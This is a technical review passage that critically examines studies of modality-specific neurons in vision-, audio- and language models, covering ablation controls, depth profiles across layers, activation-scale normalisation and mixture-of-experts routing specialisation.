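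Another possibility is that adding COCO left fewer neurons for each modality. MSVD-QA contains text, special and video tokens, and COCO adds image tokens, so if the modalities present share the neuron budget equally, each gets a quarter of it instead of a third. The other results fit this fairly well. The six masks based on both image and video data left the average at 0.45, compared with 0.37 for the other nine. Reporting the number of neurons per modality in each mask would help test this explanation.

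Huang and colleagues describe the more damaging masks as higher quality. This makes sense for finding important neurons, but by this standard a mask that ruined every task equally would rank highest, even though the neurons it selected would be unlikely to be modality-specific.

### One cell in the ablation table

To compare scores and selection rules, Huang and colleagues tested ten combinations of scores under each of the four rules. They don't name the benchmark. Since the random masks left the result at about 0.90, and TextVQA is the only benchmark on which the intact model scores 0.90, the figures are almost certainly TextVQA accuracy. These are seven of the ten combinations:

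| Score used to rank neurons | Uniform | Layer quota | Modality quota | Free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of positive activations | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Mean | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Maximum | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Half mean, half maximum | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Quarter mean, quarter maximum, half Attn-K | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.84 |
| Quarter mean, quarter maximum, half Attn-Q | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
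| All five scores equally | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 |

Most of the 40 masks had little effect on accuracy. It fell by five points or less with 28 of them, and dropped below 0.76 with only two. Weighting all five scores equally, the obvious reading of the method's definition of importance, left accuracy between 0.86 and 0.90. With free selection, it was no better than random selection. The main results include TextVQA scores as low as 0.38, so they probably come from different weights, but the paper doesn't state which.

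The accuracy of 0.17 stands out because, under the free rule, accuracy is much higher at the other ratios of mean to maximum. The formulas in the previous section imply that the attention scores are close to the plain mean, so the two mixed rows with attention are roughly three parts mean and one part maximum. Under the free rule, accuracy is 0.85 with the maximum alone, 0.17 with equal parts mean and maximum, 0.80 to 0.84 with roughly three parts mean to one part maximum, and 0.89 with the mean alone. A few indispensable neurons might be selected only when the parts are equal, or something may have gone wrong in that run. Repeating the test with nearby weights and different samples would show which.

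The paper names the modality quota as the most effective rule and the uniform rule as the worst, although the 0.17 came from the free rule. The modality quota gave the lowest accuracy for five of the ten score combinations, but its average of 0.84 was the same as the layer quota's and barely below the uniform rule's 0.86. The free rule averaged 0.80 with the 0.17 and 0.87 without it, so whether it is the strongest or the weakest of the four depends on that one result. A better argument for the modality quota, which Huang and colleagues also make, is that it stops one modality from taking most of the budget.

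### Important to what?

The main masks switch off the neurons selected for all modalities at once. A mask found on TextVQA includes neurons for both the question and the image, so either group could be responsible if the model does worse.

MMLU has no images, so performance on it gives some idea of how specific the damage is. Guessing on its four-option questions scores 0.25, and the intact Qwen2-VL scores 0.44 above that. The MSVD-QA mask removed 57% of this margin. It also removed 58% of the model's accuracy on TextVQA, where guessing scores close to zero. By this measure, neurons found on video questions mattered about as much for plain-text exam questions as for questions about photographs.

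The masks found on image data look even less specific. The COCO mask removed 39% of the margin on MMLU and 11% of the accuracy on TextVQA. The MMLU mask came closest to a specific effect. With it, the model lost 23% on MMLU and only 3% on TextVQA, but caption quality also fell.

The results for Qwen2-Audio were the reverse of what one would expect from audio-specific neurons. Switching off the neurons found on LibriSpeech, a collection of recorded English speech, lowered the model's speech transcription score only from 0.94 to 0.85, but lowered its accuracy on MMLU from 0.40 to 0.01. The set of neurons that hurt transcription most when switched off was found on MMLU, which contains no audio, and lowered the score to 0.53.

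An accuracy of 0.01 on four-option questions is also far below the 0.25 expected from guessing, so the model had probably stopped answering with a letter rather than just lost its knowledge. It could still transcribe most speech, so the mask hadn't broken the model completely or removed its ability to process sound.

In one experiment, Huang and colleagues masked the text, special and image neurons separately, and found that captions got worse as they masked more modalities. However, captioning needs both the image and the prompt, and masking more modalities also meant masking more neurons. In 100 captioning samples, masking a modality's neurons reduced the attention linking its tokens to the last token. Neither result shows whether the model could do a text-only task without its image neurons.

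### How few neurons can stop a model

Some neurons are so important to the whole model that switching them off can't show whether they are modality-specific. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, looked for the smallest group of neurons whose loss makes a model useless. They asked the model to describe the object in each image, using 300 images for each of ten kinds of object, such as dogs and pencil boxes. For LLaVA-1.5, they ranked neurons by the size of their activation. For InstructBLIP, they multiplied this by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the activation would affect the model's error.

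They then switched off units from the top of the list until the model failed on 100 new images. They counted it as failing when its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose tenfold and its description no longer matched the picture. Switching off only five units made LLaVA-1.5 fail, and they were the same five for all ten kinds of object. Its perplexity rose from between 2 and 3 to more than 7,000, and it produced only end-of-sentence tokens.

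The failure also occurred with text-only input. Switching off the same number of random units had a negligible effect, as in the test by Huang and colleagues. So switching off a selected group can harm performance on image tasks more than switching off random neurons does, even if the group has nothing to do with images.

Lu and colleagues also report a collapse after masking four "neurons" at another point in the feed-forward block. These four are coordinates of the block's output vector, not neurons in the usual sense, and setting one to zero removes what all 11,008 neurons in the layer add to that coordinate. The five units are real neurons, masked at the block's gate, where setting a value to zero switches off the corresponding neuron.

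A model may depend on so few neurons because they help create or cancel the handful of extremely large values that persist through most layers of LLaMA-type models, whatever the input. This is only a guess, but it would explain why ranking by activation size finds these neurons so quickly.

InstructBLIP was more robust, failing only after Lu and colleagues switched off between 1,200 and 10,600 neurons, depending on the object. That is 0.3% to 3% of the neurons in its language model, a range that includes the 2% budget used for Qwen2-VL. As they switched off more neurons, the descriptions first got worse while perplexity stayed low, and then one further step made the model fail completely. A small difference between two masks could therefore produce a large difference in scores, which might account for the isolated 0.17.

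Switching off 17% to 30% of the units in LLaVA-1.5's image encoder made the descriptions stop matching the pictures, while perplexity rose no more than about fourfold. This shows a separation between image understanding and text generation, but in a component that receives only images. No one has shown a comparable separation inside the language model by switching off neurons. Future tests would benefit from first identifying the few indispensable neurons and leaving them out of every mask.

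### Comparing rankings in other models

Wang, Hu and Jiang (2026) used the same test in *From Heads to Neurons* to compare ways of ranking neurons. They switched off the top 1% in LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL and measured the relative loss on four tasks: answering questions about images, reading text in images, captioning, and matching images with text. They ranked neurons on 7,000 images and tested on 3,000 others.

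When neurons were selected by how often they are active, a method credited to Huang and colleagues, switching them off lowered performance by an average of 7.7% in LLaVA-1.5 and 7.5% in Qwen2.5-VL. Switching off random neurons lowered it by 1.2% and 2.0%, respectively. The method thus finds neurons that matter in two more models, though activation frequency is only one of its five scores and one of the weakest in the original table.

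Switching off neurons selected by entropy, the measure of selectivity that Huo and colleagues used for visual domains, lowered performance by only 3.6% and 0.5%, and the models improved on some tasks. Evidently, neurons can respond selectively without contributing much to performance.

For reading text in images, the two models' losses match to two decimals under each of the three activation-based rankings, which is hardly possible for two different networks. One set of losses was probably copied by mistake, which would make at least one model's averages wrong.

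Switching off the neurons ranked highest by Wang and colleagues' method did far more damage, reducing performance by 18.4% and 21.9%. The method first finds the attention heads a task depends on, then disrupts them and identifies neurons whose contribution to the correct answer shrinks. Without the attention-head step, the losses were only 5.3% and 8.2%. High activation is again a poor guide to importance, and a neuron's effect depends on the input it receives from attention. But like Pan and colleagues' score, the method uses only the last token, and it groups neurons by task, so it can't identify which ones process the image.

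*Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* sorts neurons into the right categories for that question, but it tests removal only for the unknown neurons. Xu and colleagues removed increasing numbers of them from LLaVA-1.5 and compared the results with removing the same number of random neurons. GPT-4 graded the model's answers to 1,000 questions about images.

| Share of neurons removed | Accuracy without unknown neurons | Accuracy without random neurons |
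|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.6 | 65.6 |
| 3.2% | 64.1 | 62.9 |
| 6.4% | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| 10.2% | 60.3 | 55.9 |
| 14.6% | 58.9 | 54.3 |

The unknown neurons matter less than average, as their weak responses suggest, but switching them off still worsens the model's performance. One reason may be that the study's thresholds also class a neuron as unknown if it responds very strongly to just one or two tokens.

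Removing 3.2% of the neurons at random lowered performance by 2.7 points, and removing 6.4% lowered it by 7.9. Since random removal is harmless only when few neurons are removed, the near-total failure of Qwen2-VL at 5% would need to be compared with the effect of a random mask of the same size.

### A two-way test

A convincing test of specificity has to show that a mask spares something. Let $d_{m,t}$ be the share of performance above chance that the model loses on tasks of type $t$ when the neurons for modality $m$ are off. If the neurons are modality-specific, both of these should hold:

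$$d_{\text{image},\,\text{image}} > d_{\text{image},\,\text{text}}, \qquad d_{\text{text},\,\text{text}} > d_{\text{text},\,\text{image}}.$$

Neuropsychologists call this pattern a double dissociation when they find it in patients with brain damage. One inequality proves little because some tasks are more fragile than others. If any disturbance degrades captioning, masking "image neurons" will lower captioning scores more than MMLU scores, but masking other neurons might do the same. For a strong claim, the losses on the spared tasks should also be close to those from a control mask.

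The second inequality is harder to satisfy than the first. Questions about images contain words, and so do the answers, so switching off text neurons will also harm image tasks somewhat. Asking the same question about a photograph and about a written description of it would help, because the two tasks would then differ in little except the modality of the evidence. The mask must also apply at every token. A mask limited to image tokens can't affect a text-only task, so the model would pass the first half of the test automatically.

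Random neurons are a weak control because most neurons are nearly inactive most of the time, so setting them to zero changes almost nothing. If the selected neurons have activations around 3 and the random ones around 0.1, switching off a selected neuron disturbs the model about thirty times as much as switching off a random one, regardless of its function. A fairer control would pair each selected neuron with another in the same layer that adds a vector of similar length but shows no preference for either modality.

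*Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It spreads the damage proportionally across the layers, so that the loss of one critical layer can't explain the result, and compares this targeted damage with random removal.

Even a good control shows only that the selected neurons matter, not that they serve a specific function. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) tried to imitate two language disorders, Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia, by damaging different units of a text model. Both kinds of targeted damage impaired the model more than random damage did, but in a dense model their effects soon became hard to tell apart. The effects were easier to distinguish in a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only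 a few of many parallel feed-forward blocks.

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 come close to the two-way test, though none meets all its requirements for images and text. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* tests each culture's neurons on every culture's questions, as that test requires. Switching off the neurons chosen by its best selection method had small effects, mainly on the culture they were selected for. Qwen2.5-VL's score fell by 5.5 points on that culture and by less than 1 point on the others. Pangea's score fell by 4.3 points on the neurons' own culture.

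In the most thorough example, *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons*, Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied how three audio-language models recognise emotion, a speaker's gender, spoken language and animal sounds. For a label such as "angry", they looked for neurons that respond more to angry voices than to other voices, and also more to sentences like "The speaker feels angry" than to sentences about other emotions. They switched off growing numbers of these neurons and recorded how many it took for accuracy to fall by more than 10% and not recover, both on the task the neurons were selected for and on the other three.

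In Qwen2.5-Omni, emotion recognition began to fail with 1,618 neurons switched off, while the other tasks began to fail only at 71,812. The target task failed first in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. Each of the four tasks served as both target and control, so the fragility of one task can't explain the pattern. Lin and colleagues also used different samples for selecting neurons and for testing them. Five random sets of equal size did much less damage when switched off.

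One of the ten successes is unreliable because it held in only 39% of resampled tests. Both failures came from DeSTA2.5-Audio, the only one of the three models whose language model stayed frozen during audio training.

The study also tried the opposite of switching neurons off. Pushing the "happy" neurons in a direction computed from text alone could make Qwen2.5-Omni report a happy speaker for every silent recording, compared with 45% for the best random set. On the emotion task in this experiment, the selected neurons also outperformed random sets with the same number of neurons in each layer. The switching-off test did not include this layer-matched control.

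This experiment shows that neurons can be specific to emotion, but not whether any are specific to recognizing emotion in audio. The neurons are shared between audio and text by design, and the control tasks all use audio. Lin and colleagues also switched off a comparison set of the neurons that respond most to audio, which did about as much damage as switching off the shared neurons. They did not test the model on emotion in written text with that set switched off, which would be needed to answer the question.

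The only double dissociation between images and text comes from a training experiment. Jin and colleagues trained a language model to use images and varied which of their groups of neurons could change. Letting the text group change lowered the average on three language benchmarks from 54.4 to 51.5 and hardly affected three image benchmarks. Freezing the image group left the language average unchanged and lowered the image average from 72.7 to 70.5.

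Much of the drop in the image average from freezing the image neurons may come from having fewer neurons free to learn, whichever ones they are. Freezing the neurons important to neither modality, a smaller group, also lowered the image average, to 71.4. Per neuron, freezing the image group lowered it only about 30% more.

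## Counting the selected neurons layer by layer

Researchers count the selected neurons in each layer to find out where they are, since switching neurons off can show that a model needs them but not their location. These counts form a depth profile, and *MINER* bases its claim about shallow layers on one. Other groups have published profiles for similar models, with peaks near the input, in the middle and near the output.

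| Study | Models (layers) | Sample | Neurons selected | Where most of them are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Qwen2-VL (28), Qwen2-Audio (32) | Exam questions, captioned images, videos, sound recordings | Up to 2%, by importance to each modality | Shallow layers, with a small group in the last ones |
| *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* | LLaVA-1.5, InternVL 2.5 (32 each) | 23,000 images with descriptions | About 10,000 of each type, by response to image and text tokens | Visual and text neurons: early and middle layers. Multi-modal neurons: deep layers |
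| Huo and colleagues | LLaVA-NeXT, InstructBLIP (32 each) | Image questions from five visual domains | The 1% with the lowest entropy across domains | An intermediate layer, with a second rise near the output |
| Fu and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL, InstructBLIP (32 each) | Questions about facts, asked with text, a picture or both | The top 50, 100 and 1,000, by contribution to the answer | Deep layers, but shallower in InstructBLIP when there is a picture |
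| Lin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Omni (28) | Recordings and sentences expressing five emotions | Those specific to an emotion in both audio and text | The last quarter of the layers |

### The profile in *MINER*

Huang and colleagues present their profile as a set of plots. They report that most of the selected neurons are in the shallow layers and a small portion are in the final ones, but they don't say where "shallow" ends or what share of the selected neurons those layers contain.

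An appendix plots the profile for every combination of datasets, 15 for Qwen2-VL and seven for Qwen2-Audio. These 22 profiles are not independent evidence, because each combination's scores are the sum of its datasets' scores. All 15 profiles for Qwen2-VL, for example, come from the same four tables. A dataset with unusually high scores could also dominate every combination that includes it.

The selection rule matters even more. The uniform rule and the layer quota fix the number of neurons per layer in advance, so only the modality quota and the free rule let the selected neurons concentrate in particular layers. Huang and colleagues don't say which rule they used for their plots, but it was presumably one of the latter two.

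Even with a fixed quota, the number of selected neurons can fall with depth if the plot counts each neuron once. Suppose the uniform rule picks 100 neurons for each of four modalities in every layer. A shallow layer where the four lists don't overlap contributes 400 neurons to the mask, while a deep layer where they are identical contributes only 100. The mask would then look concentrated in the shallow layers because the lists overlap more in the deep ones. That change in overlap would be an interesting finding in itself, and arguably closer to what "modality-specific" suggests. A separate count of the neurons on exactly one list would show it.

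### Image and text neurons in LLaVA-1.5

The best evidence for early specialisation comes from *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, because its method compares the modalities directly. Xu and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on 23,000 images with detailed descriptions from the model's training data. The probability that one of the model's 352,256 neurons is visual is the share of that neuron's 50 top samples that count as visual, and the probabilities for the other types are calculated the same way.

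Most neurons do not belong clearly to one type. About 5.4% have a probability above 80% of being visual, 14.2% of being text, 5.5% of being multi-modal and 5.7% of being unknown. The remaining 69% do not pass 80% for any type. To count neurons by layer, Xu and colleagues took the top 3% for each type, or roughly 10,000 neurons per type. This selection includes over half of the clearly visual neurons but only about a fifth of the clearly text neurons.

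Visual and text neurons were frequent in the early and middle layers and rare in the deep ones, while multi-modal neurons were more frequent in the deep layers. This only partly supports *MINER*, since "early and middle" covers much more of the network than "shallow" does. It also suggests that a single layer-by-layer count of all selected neurons could hide opposite trends.

The choice among neurons with tied scores could affect the profile. Each score is a share of 50 samples, so it can take only 51 values, and about 50,000 text neurons fall on the ten values above 80%. A cut at 10,000 neurons will almost certainly fall within a group of tied neurons, and the paper doesn't specify which of them were kept. If the code kept those that came first in its list, and the list ran from the first layer to the last, early layers would be overrepresented. This can't explain the whole result, because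 the same procedure put multi-modal neurons in deep layers. Plotting every neuron above 80% would remove this uncertainty.

Xu and colleagues repeated the analysis on InternVL 2.5, which has 458,752 neurons in 32 layers. The balance between types was different, with 8.6% clearly visual neurons, 5.6% text and 3.5% multi-modal. They suggest that the increase in visual neurons may reflect that model's greater emphasis on images and video. The distribution across layers still followed the same trend, so it doesn't seem to depend on how many neurons of each type a model has.

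Each text in this sample describes its picture, which makes it easy to find neurons that respond to the same thing in both. One neuron, for example, responds to the doughnuts in a photograph and to the word in its description. In a deep layer, the response to the word may come from image information that attention has already moved to the word's position. Counting neurons can't rule this out.

### Profiles that peak later

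Huo and colleagues found a different pattern in LLaVA-NeXT and InstructBLIP, where the number of domain-specific neurons peaked at an intermediate layer, fell sharply and rose again near the output. They selected neurons separately in the image encoder, the projector and the language model because activation patterns differ between these parts. Inside the image encoders, the domain-specific neurons were mostly in shallow and intermediate layers. Neurons specific to documents were concentrated near the input, which Huo and colleagues link to the simple lines and shapes in documents.

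Their result doesn't contradict *MINER*, because it concerns neurons that distinguish domains rather than modalities. Every domain in the study combines images with questions, so the entropy score selects neurons that distinguish, say, satellite pictures from medical scans. A neuron that responds to all images and no text would have high entropy and would not be selected. The number of selected neurons also ranged from 423 for documents to 2,120 for satellite images in LLaVA-NeXT's language model, so the combined profile mostly reflects a few domains.

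Fu and colleagues, who also use the term "modality-specific neurons", come closer to a direct challenge. In LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL, the neurons that contributed most to the answer were mainly in deep layers, whether the question named the subject in text, showed it in a picture or did both. In InstructBLIP, these neurons were in deep layers for the text-only question but in clearly shallower layers for the two versions with a picture.

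A score based on the answer favours deep layers because it counts only what neurons add at the last token. In the second layer, little information from the photograph has reached that token. Once the information is there, only the later layers remain to turn it into words.

The shift in InstructBLIP needs another explanation, because the score is the same for all three versions of the question. Fu and colleagues point to the Q-Former, a module that condenses the image into a small number of vectors before the language model receives it. However, Qwen-VL also uses a module that condenses the image, and its neurons stay in the deep layers. The three models differ in several ways at once, so it's hard to tell which difference explains the shift.

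Wang and colleagues, who also measure neurons by their effect on the answer, found the top 1% for each task mainly in layers 10 to 20 and beyond layer 25. They counted each task and model separately, and the layers where these neurons were concentrated varied with the task. The group in layers 10 to 20 shows that even an answer-based score doesn't necessarily select only neurons near the output. Layer numbers aren't directly comparable across models of different depths, since layer 25 is 78% of the way through a 32-layer model but 89% of the way through a 28-layer one.

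### One model, four profiles

These studies differ in their models, samples and scores, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the score. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* isolates that effect, but for neurons sensitive to culture rather than modality. It applies four scores to the same version of LLaVA, built on the language model Mistral, and counts the neurons selected for all cultures together.

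| Score | Layers with the most selected neurons |
|---|---|
| LAP and LAPE, based on how often a neuron is active | The earliest and latest, with few in layers 21–27 |
| MAD | 15–24 |
| ConAct, based on a margin between cultures | Relatively more in layers 0–6 |

Layers 21 to 24 are among the layers with the most selected neurons by one score and among those with the fewest by two others. Even with correct counts, someone who used only MAD could have concluded that a vision-language model handles culture in its middle and later layers, while someone who used only ConAct might have concluded that it does so in its early layers.

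The study also includes Pangea, whose profile closely resembles Qwen2.5-VL's. Both have 28 layers and language models from the same family, which suggests that a profile comes partly from the language model rather than from multimodal training. In both models, the neurons for the combined group of Spanish-speaking cultures concentrated in layers 0 to 5, unlike those for other cultures. So the profile can also change with the categories being compared, even when the model and the score stay the same.

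Results with the entropy score support the same conclusion. Tang and colleagues found language-specific neurons near the first and last layers of LLaMA-2, whereas Huo and colleagues found a peak in the intermediate layers for neurons specific to visual domains.

### When one layer has larger activations

Four of the five scores in *MINER* grow with the size of a neuron's activations, and Huang and colleagues describe no step that puts the layers on a common scale. A layer with generally larger activations will therefore have more neurons selected, even if they are no more specialised than those in other layers.

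Suppose a model has two layers with four neurons each, and activations in layer 1 are on average ten times as large as those in layer 2. The scores below are mean activations on image tokens. We normalise each score by dividing it by the average for its layer.

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores | 13, 11, 9, 7 | 1.8, 1.4, 0.6, 0.2 |
| Layer average | 10 | 1 |
| Normalised scores | 1.3, 1.1, 0.9, 0.7 | 1.8, 1.4, 0.6, 0.2 |
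| Neurons in the top four, raw scores | 4 | 0 |
| Neurons in the top four, normalised scores | 2 | 2 |
| Neurons in the top two, raw scores | 2 | 0 |
| Neurons in the top two, normalised scores | 0 | 2 |

The same neurons give different layer counts depending on normalisation and the selection budget. With raw scores, all the selected neurons are in layer 1. After normalisation, a budget of four gives an even split across layers, and a budget of two gives the opposite of the raw-score profile.

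Subtracting one modality's score from the other's doesn't solve this. If every neuron's text score is half its image score, the differences are 6.5, 5.5, 4.5 and 3.5 in layer 1, and 0.9, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 in layer 2, so all four selected neurons are still in layer 1. Dividing the difference by the sum of the two scores gives one third for all eight neurons, so neither layer has an advantage. The share of positive activations is also unaffected by scale, because multiplying an activation by ten doesn't change its sign. A profile based on that share alone would be an easy check on *MINER*, since it's already one of the five scores.

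#### Evidence from real models

Layers in real models do differ in this way. *Mitigating Quantization Errors Due to Activation Spikes in GLU-Based LLMs* (2024) examines these differences because very large values make it hard to store a model's numbers with fewer bits. Most of the language models with gated feed-forward blocks had large input activations near the first and last layers, while models without gates had no such spikes. Qwen2-VL's language model has gated blocks, and Huang and colleagues found their neurons in roughly the same layers.

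*Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that in LLaMA-3.2-1B, a small text model, the three largest values in the residual stream jump once, at the second layer, where a single feed-forward block triggers them. They then stay almost unchanged until the late layers. The neurons that produce the jump would probably rank very high by maximum activation, whatever the input.

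In many models, such extreme values occur mainly on the first token. In Qwen2-VL's chat format, that token is a special marker, so most of the neurons selected for special tokens could be ones that respond to the start of the input. Repeating the count without the first token would show how much of the shallow peak depends on it.

This plausibly explains part of the profile in *MINER*, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it, and a result from Xu and colleagues suggests it doesn't. They scale each neuron's activations so that its maximum becomes 10, and set negative values to zero. In the example above, this would remove the tenfold difference between the layers. Xu and colleagues still found that visual and text neurons were more frequent in the early and middle layers.

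#### Choosing a common scale

Dividing by the layer average has drawbacks too. If layer 1 really does ten times as much to the residual stream, its neurons may deserve their places. But activation alone can't show this, because the length of a neuron's output vector also counts, and so does the length of the token's existing vector. Later layers normalise that vector before using it, so the same addition counts for less when the vector is long, as it often is in deep layers. A more meaningful score would be

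$$r_{i,n} = \frac{|H_{i,n}|\,\|u_n\|}{\|a_i\|},$$

the length of what neuron $n$ adds to token $i$, divided by the length of the vector it adds to.

Strict normalisation within each layer can also hide differences between layers. Because Jin and colleagues select enough neurons to cover 80% of the total score in every layer, even a layer that hardly affected the model would contribute thousands of neurons. Neurons important to both modalities form the largest group in most layers, and the proportions vary somewhat with depth. These counts show the mix within each layer but are weak evidence of which layers matter most for images.

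The scale problem may also affect late peaks. Lin and colleagues found 48% to 73% of each set of emotion neurons in the last quarter of Qwen2.5-Omni's layers, where an even spread would put 25%. They subtracted each neuron's average activation for the other emotions, because some neurons are highly active for every label. They then ranked neurons from all layers together without rescaling each layer. As the example shows, subtraction leaves larger differences in layers with larger activations, and these layers can also be at the end of the network.

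Their random sets, which match the number of selected neurons in each layer, show that the steering effect doesn't come from depth alone, but they don't rule out that the late peak would disappear if activations were measured on a common scale across layers. Still, the multi-modal neurons in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5 also peak in late layers, and activation size can't explain that peak.

### An early peak without training

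An even spread across layers may also be the wrong baseline. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) tracked where concept-specific neurons lie in a text model during training. The first layer already had the highest concentration before training, when the weights were random, and this pattern was stronger by step 1,000. Later in training, the concentration was still high in the first layers, fell to its lowest point at layer 10, and peaked twice more in later layers. The last layer, layer 24, had very few.

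Random neurons can appear specialised because the first layer receives token vectors that attention has hardly mixed. The same could happen with modalities. Let $\mu_{\text{image}}$ and $\mu_{\text{text}}$ be the average vectors of the image and text tokens entering the first layer. Before the nonlinear function, a neuron with weights $w$ has an average response that differs between the modalities by

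$$w \cdot (\mu_{\text{image}} - \mu_{\text{text}}).$$

If the two averages differ, this is nonzero for almost any random $w$. Some neurons will therefore respond more strongly to images and others to text before any training. This difference in response may be too small to pass Xu and colleagues' thresholds, and it isn't clear how deep into an untrained network it would persist.

A useful control would run the same selection on a copy of the model whose language model has random weights. Subtracting the copy's neuron count at each layer from the trained model's would show how much specialisation training produced at that depth. Neither Huang and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues report such a control.

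### Preferring a modality and producing an answer

The early and late peaks conflict less than they seem to, because they come from different kinds of scores and the same model can have both. Scores based on activations measure which tokens a neuron responds to. In LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL 2.5, the neurons that clearly prefer image or text tokens are mostly in the early and middle layers. Scores based on the output identify which neurons push the model towards its answer, and in most of the models tested these are in the middle or deep layers.

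Both are called "modality-specific neurons", which makes the results look more contradictory than they are. Fu and colleagues' finding of such neurons in deep layers is consistent with a preference for images in early layers, and that preference doesn't imply that the model stores its knowledge of pictured things in those early layers.

*MINER*'s layer-by-layer count is weaker evidence than the one from Xu and colleagues. The two agree on the early layers, but *MINER*'s scores measure a neuron's importance to a modality without measuring its selectivity for that modality, and they also depend on the size of each layer's activations. A recount that puts all layers on a common scale could confirm the concentration in shallow layers or shift part of it towards the middle layers.

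## Checking the depth pattern against expert routing

Researchers can check the depth pattern without choosing an activation score by using mixture-of-experts models. In each layer, a router sends each token to a few of the parallel feed-forward blocks, called experts, so researchers can count how many image and text tokens reach each expert.

Expert counts also don't depend on how large a layer's activations are. If the router picks eight experts for every token, 1,000 tokens produce 8,000 assignments in every layer.

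### How a router picks experts

The router multiplies a token's vector $h$ by a matrix $W_r$ with one row per expert, turns the results into probabilities, and keeps the $K$ experts with the highest ones:

$$p = \text{softmax}(W_r h), \qquad \text{output} = \sum_{e \,\in\, \text{top } K} \alpha_e\,E_e(h).$$

Here $E_e(h)$ is the output of expert $e$, and the weights $\alpha_e$ are the selected probabilities rescaled to sum to one. Each layer of Aria (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) has 64 such experts with 1,664 neurons each, and the router picks six for each token. Two more experts process every token, so they can't specialise in this sense.

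Training usually penalises uneven use of experts, because a router may otherwise send nearly everything to a few of them. This penalty can hide specialisation. If it applies to a text-only batch, it pushes text tokens towards every expert, including those that would otherwise have specialised in images. Half the experts can take the images and half the text without any penalty if the batch mixes both modalities. Xu, Hong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Seeing but Not Thinking* that early models balanced the load over small batches, often from a single domain, while newer ones such as Qwen3 balance it over much larger batches.

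Balancing also ties the number of image experts to the share of image tokens in the training data. If three quarters of the training tokens come from images and eight equally loaded experts separate the modalities completely, six will handle images and two will handle text, regardless of how much capacity images need. But the penalty normally applies in every layer, so it seems more likely to reduce differences between layers than to create them.

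### A specialisation score for one layer

Shukor, Fini and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models*, start from the share $q$ of an expert's tokens that are text. The binary entropy

$$H(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$$

is 0 when all the tokens come from one modality and 1 when the mix is even. A layer's specialisation score is the average of $1 - H(q)$ over its experts. Suppose a layer has four experts, and its router sends each of 100 image tokens and 100 text tokens to one of them.

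| | Expert A | Expert B | Expert C | Expert D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image tokens | 40 | 40 | 15 | 5 |
| Text tokens | 0 | 10 | 15 | 75 |
| Text share $q$ | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| $1 - H(q)$ | 1 | 0.28 | 0 | 0.66 |

The layer's score of 0.49 is an average that weights every expert equally, although D handles 80 tokens and C only 30. Weighting by load gives 0.53. When the two modalities have the same number of tokens, the weighted score equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how differently image and text tokens spread over the experts. Other studies of routing use that divergence or a distance based on it, so their results are fairly comparable with this one.

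Unequal token counts can badly distort the score. With 576 image tokens and 12 text tokens, if routing were independent of modality, about 2% of each expert's tokens would be text and the layer would score 0.86. The same tokens pass through every layer, so the imbalance would raise the whole curve without producing a peak at any particular depth. Shukor and colleagues plot normalised token counts for each expert, but they don't specify in their definition of the score whether it uses them.

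### High near the input, lower in the middle

Shukor and colleagues computed the score for a model they had trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens of images and text. The model uses about 1 billion parameters per token and has eight experts per layer, with each token routed to one of them. Specialisation was high in the early layers, lower in the middle and higher again in the last layers. The first layer had the most experts that served a single modality. The curve had a similar shape for captioned images and for web documents that mix pictures with text, so one dataset's token balance is unlikely to explain it. However, they tested only this arrangement of experts, and they note that other routing or balancing methods might give different results.

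*Seeing but Not Thinking* reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a much larger model with 48 layers, 128 experts per layer and eight experts per token. Xu and colleagues turned a set of written instructions into images and compared how often the router picked each expert for the text and image versions. They called an expert visual if its rate was more than 20 percentage points higher for the images. These experts were concentrated in the early and final layers. Mathematics experts, which they found by comparing arithmetic problems with general instructions, clustered in layers 6 to 42 and hardly overlapped with the visual ones.

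Using the same content in both versions is a strength because it keeps a difference in subject from being mistaken for a difference in modality. But the images are pages of printed words, and experts that specialise in photographs might be in other layers.

The threshold is also high. An average expert receives 6.25% of the tokens, and a visual expert must receive more than three times that share of the image tokens. If a layer spread its image tokens evenly over 64 experts and its text tokens over the other 64, each expert would receive 12.5% of one modality and none of the other. The method would find no visual experts in that layer, even though the modalities were completely separated. Xu and colleagues first tried a threshold of 30 points, but it left too few experts.

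The Jensen–Shannon divergence needs no threshold. For 500 mathematics problems, each given once as text and once as an image, it was again larger in the early and final layers than in the middle.

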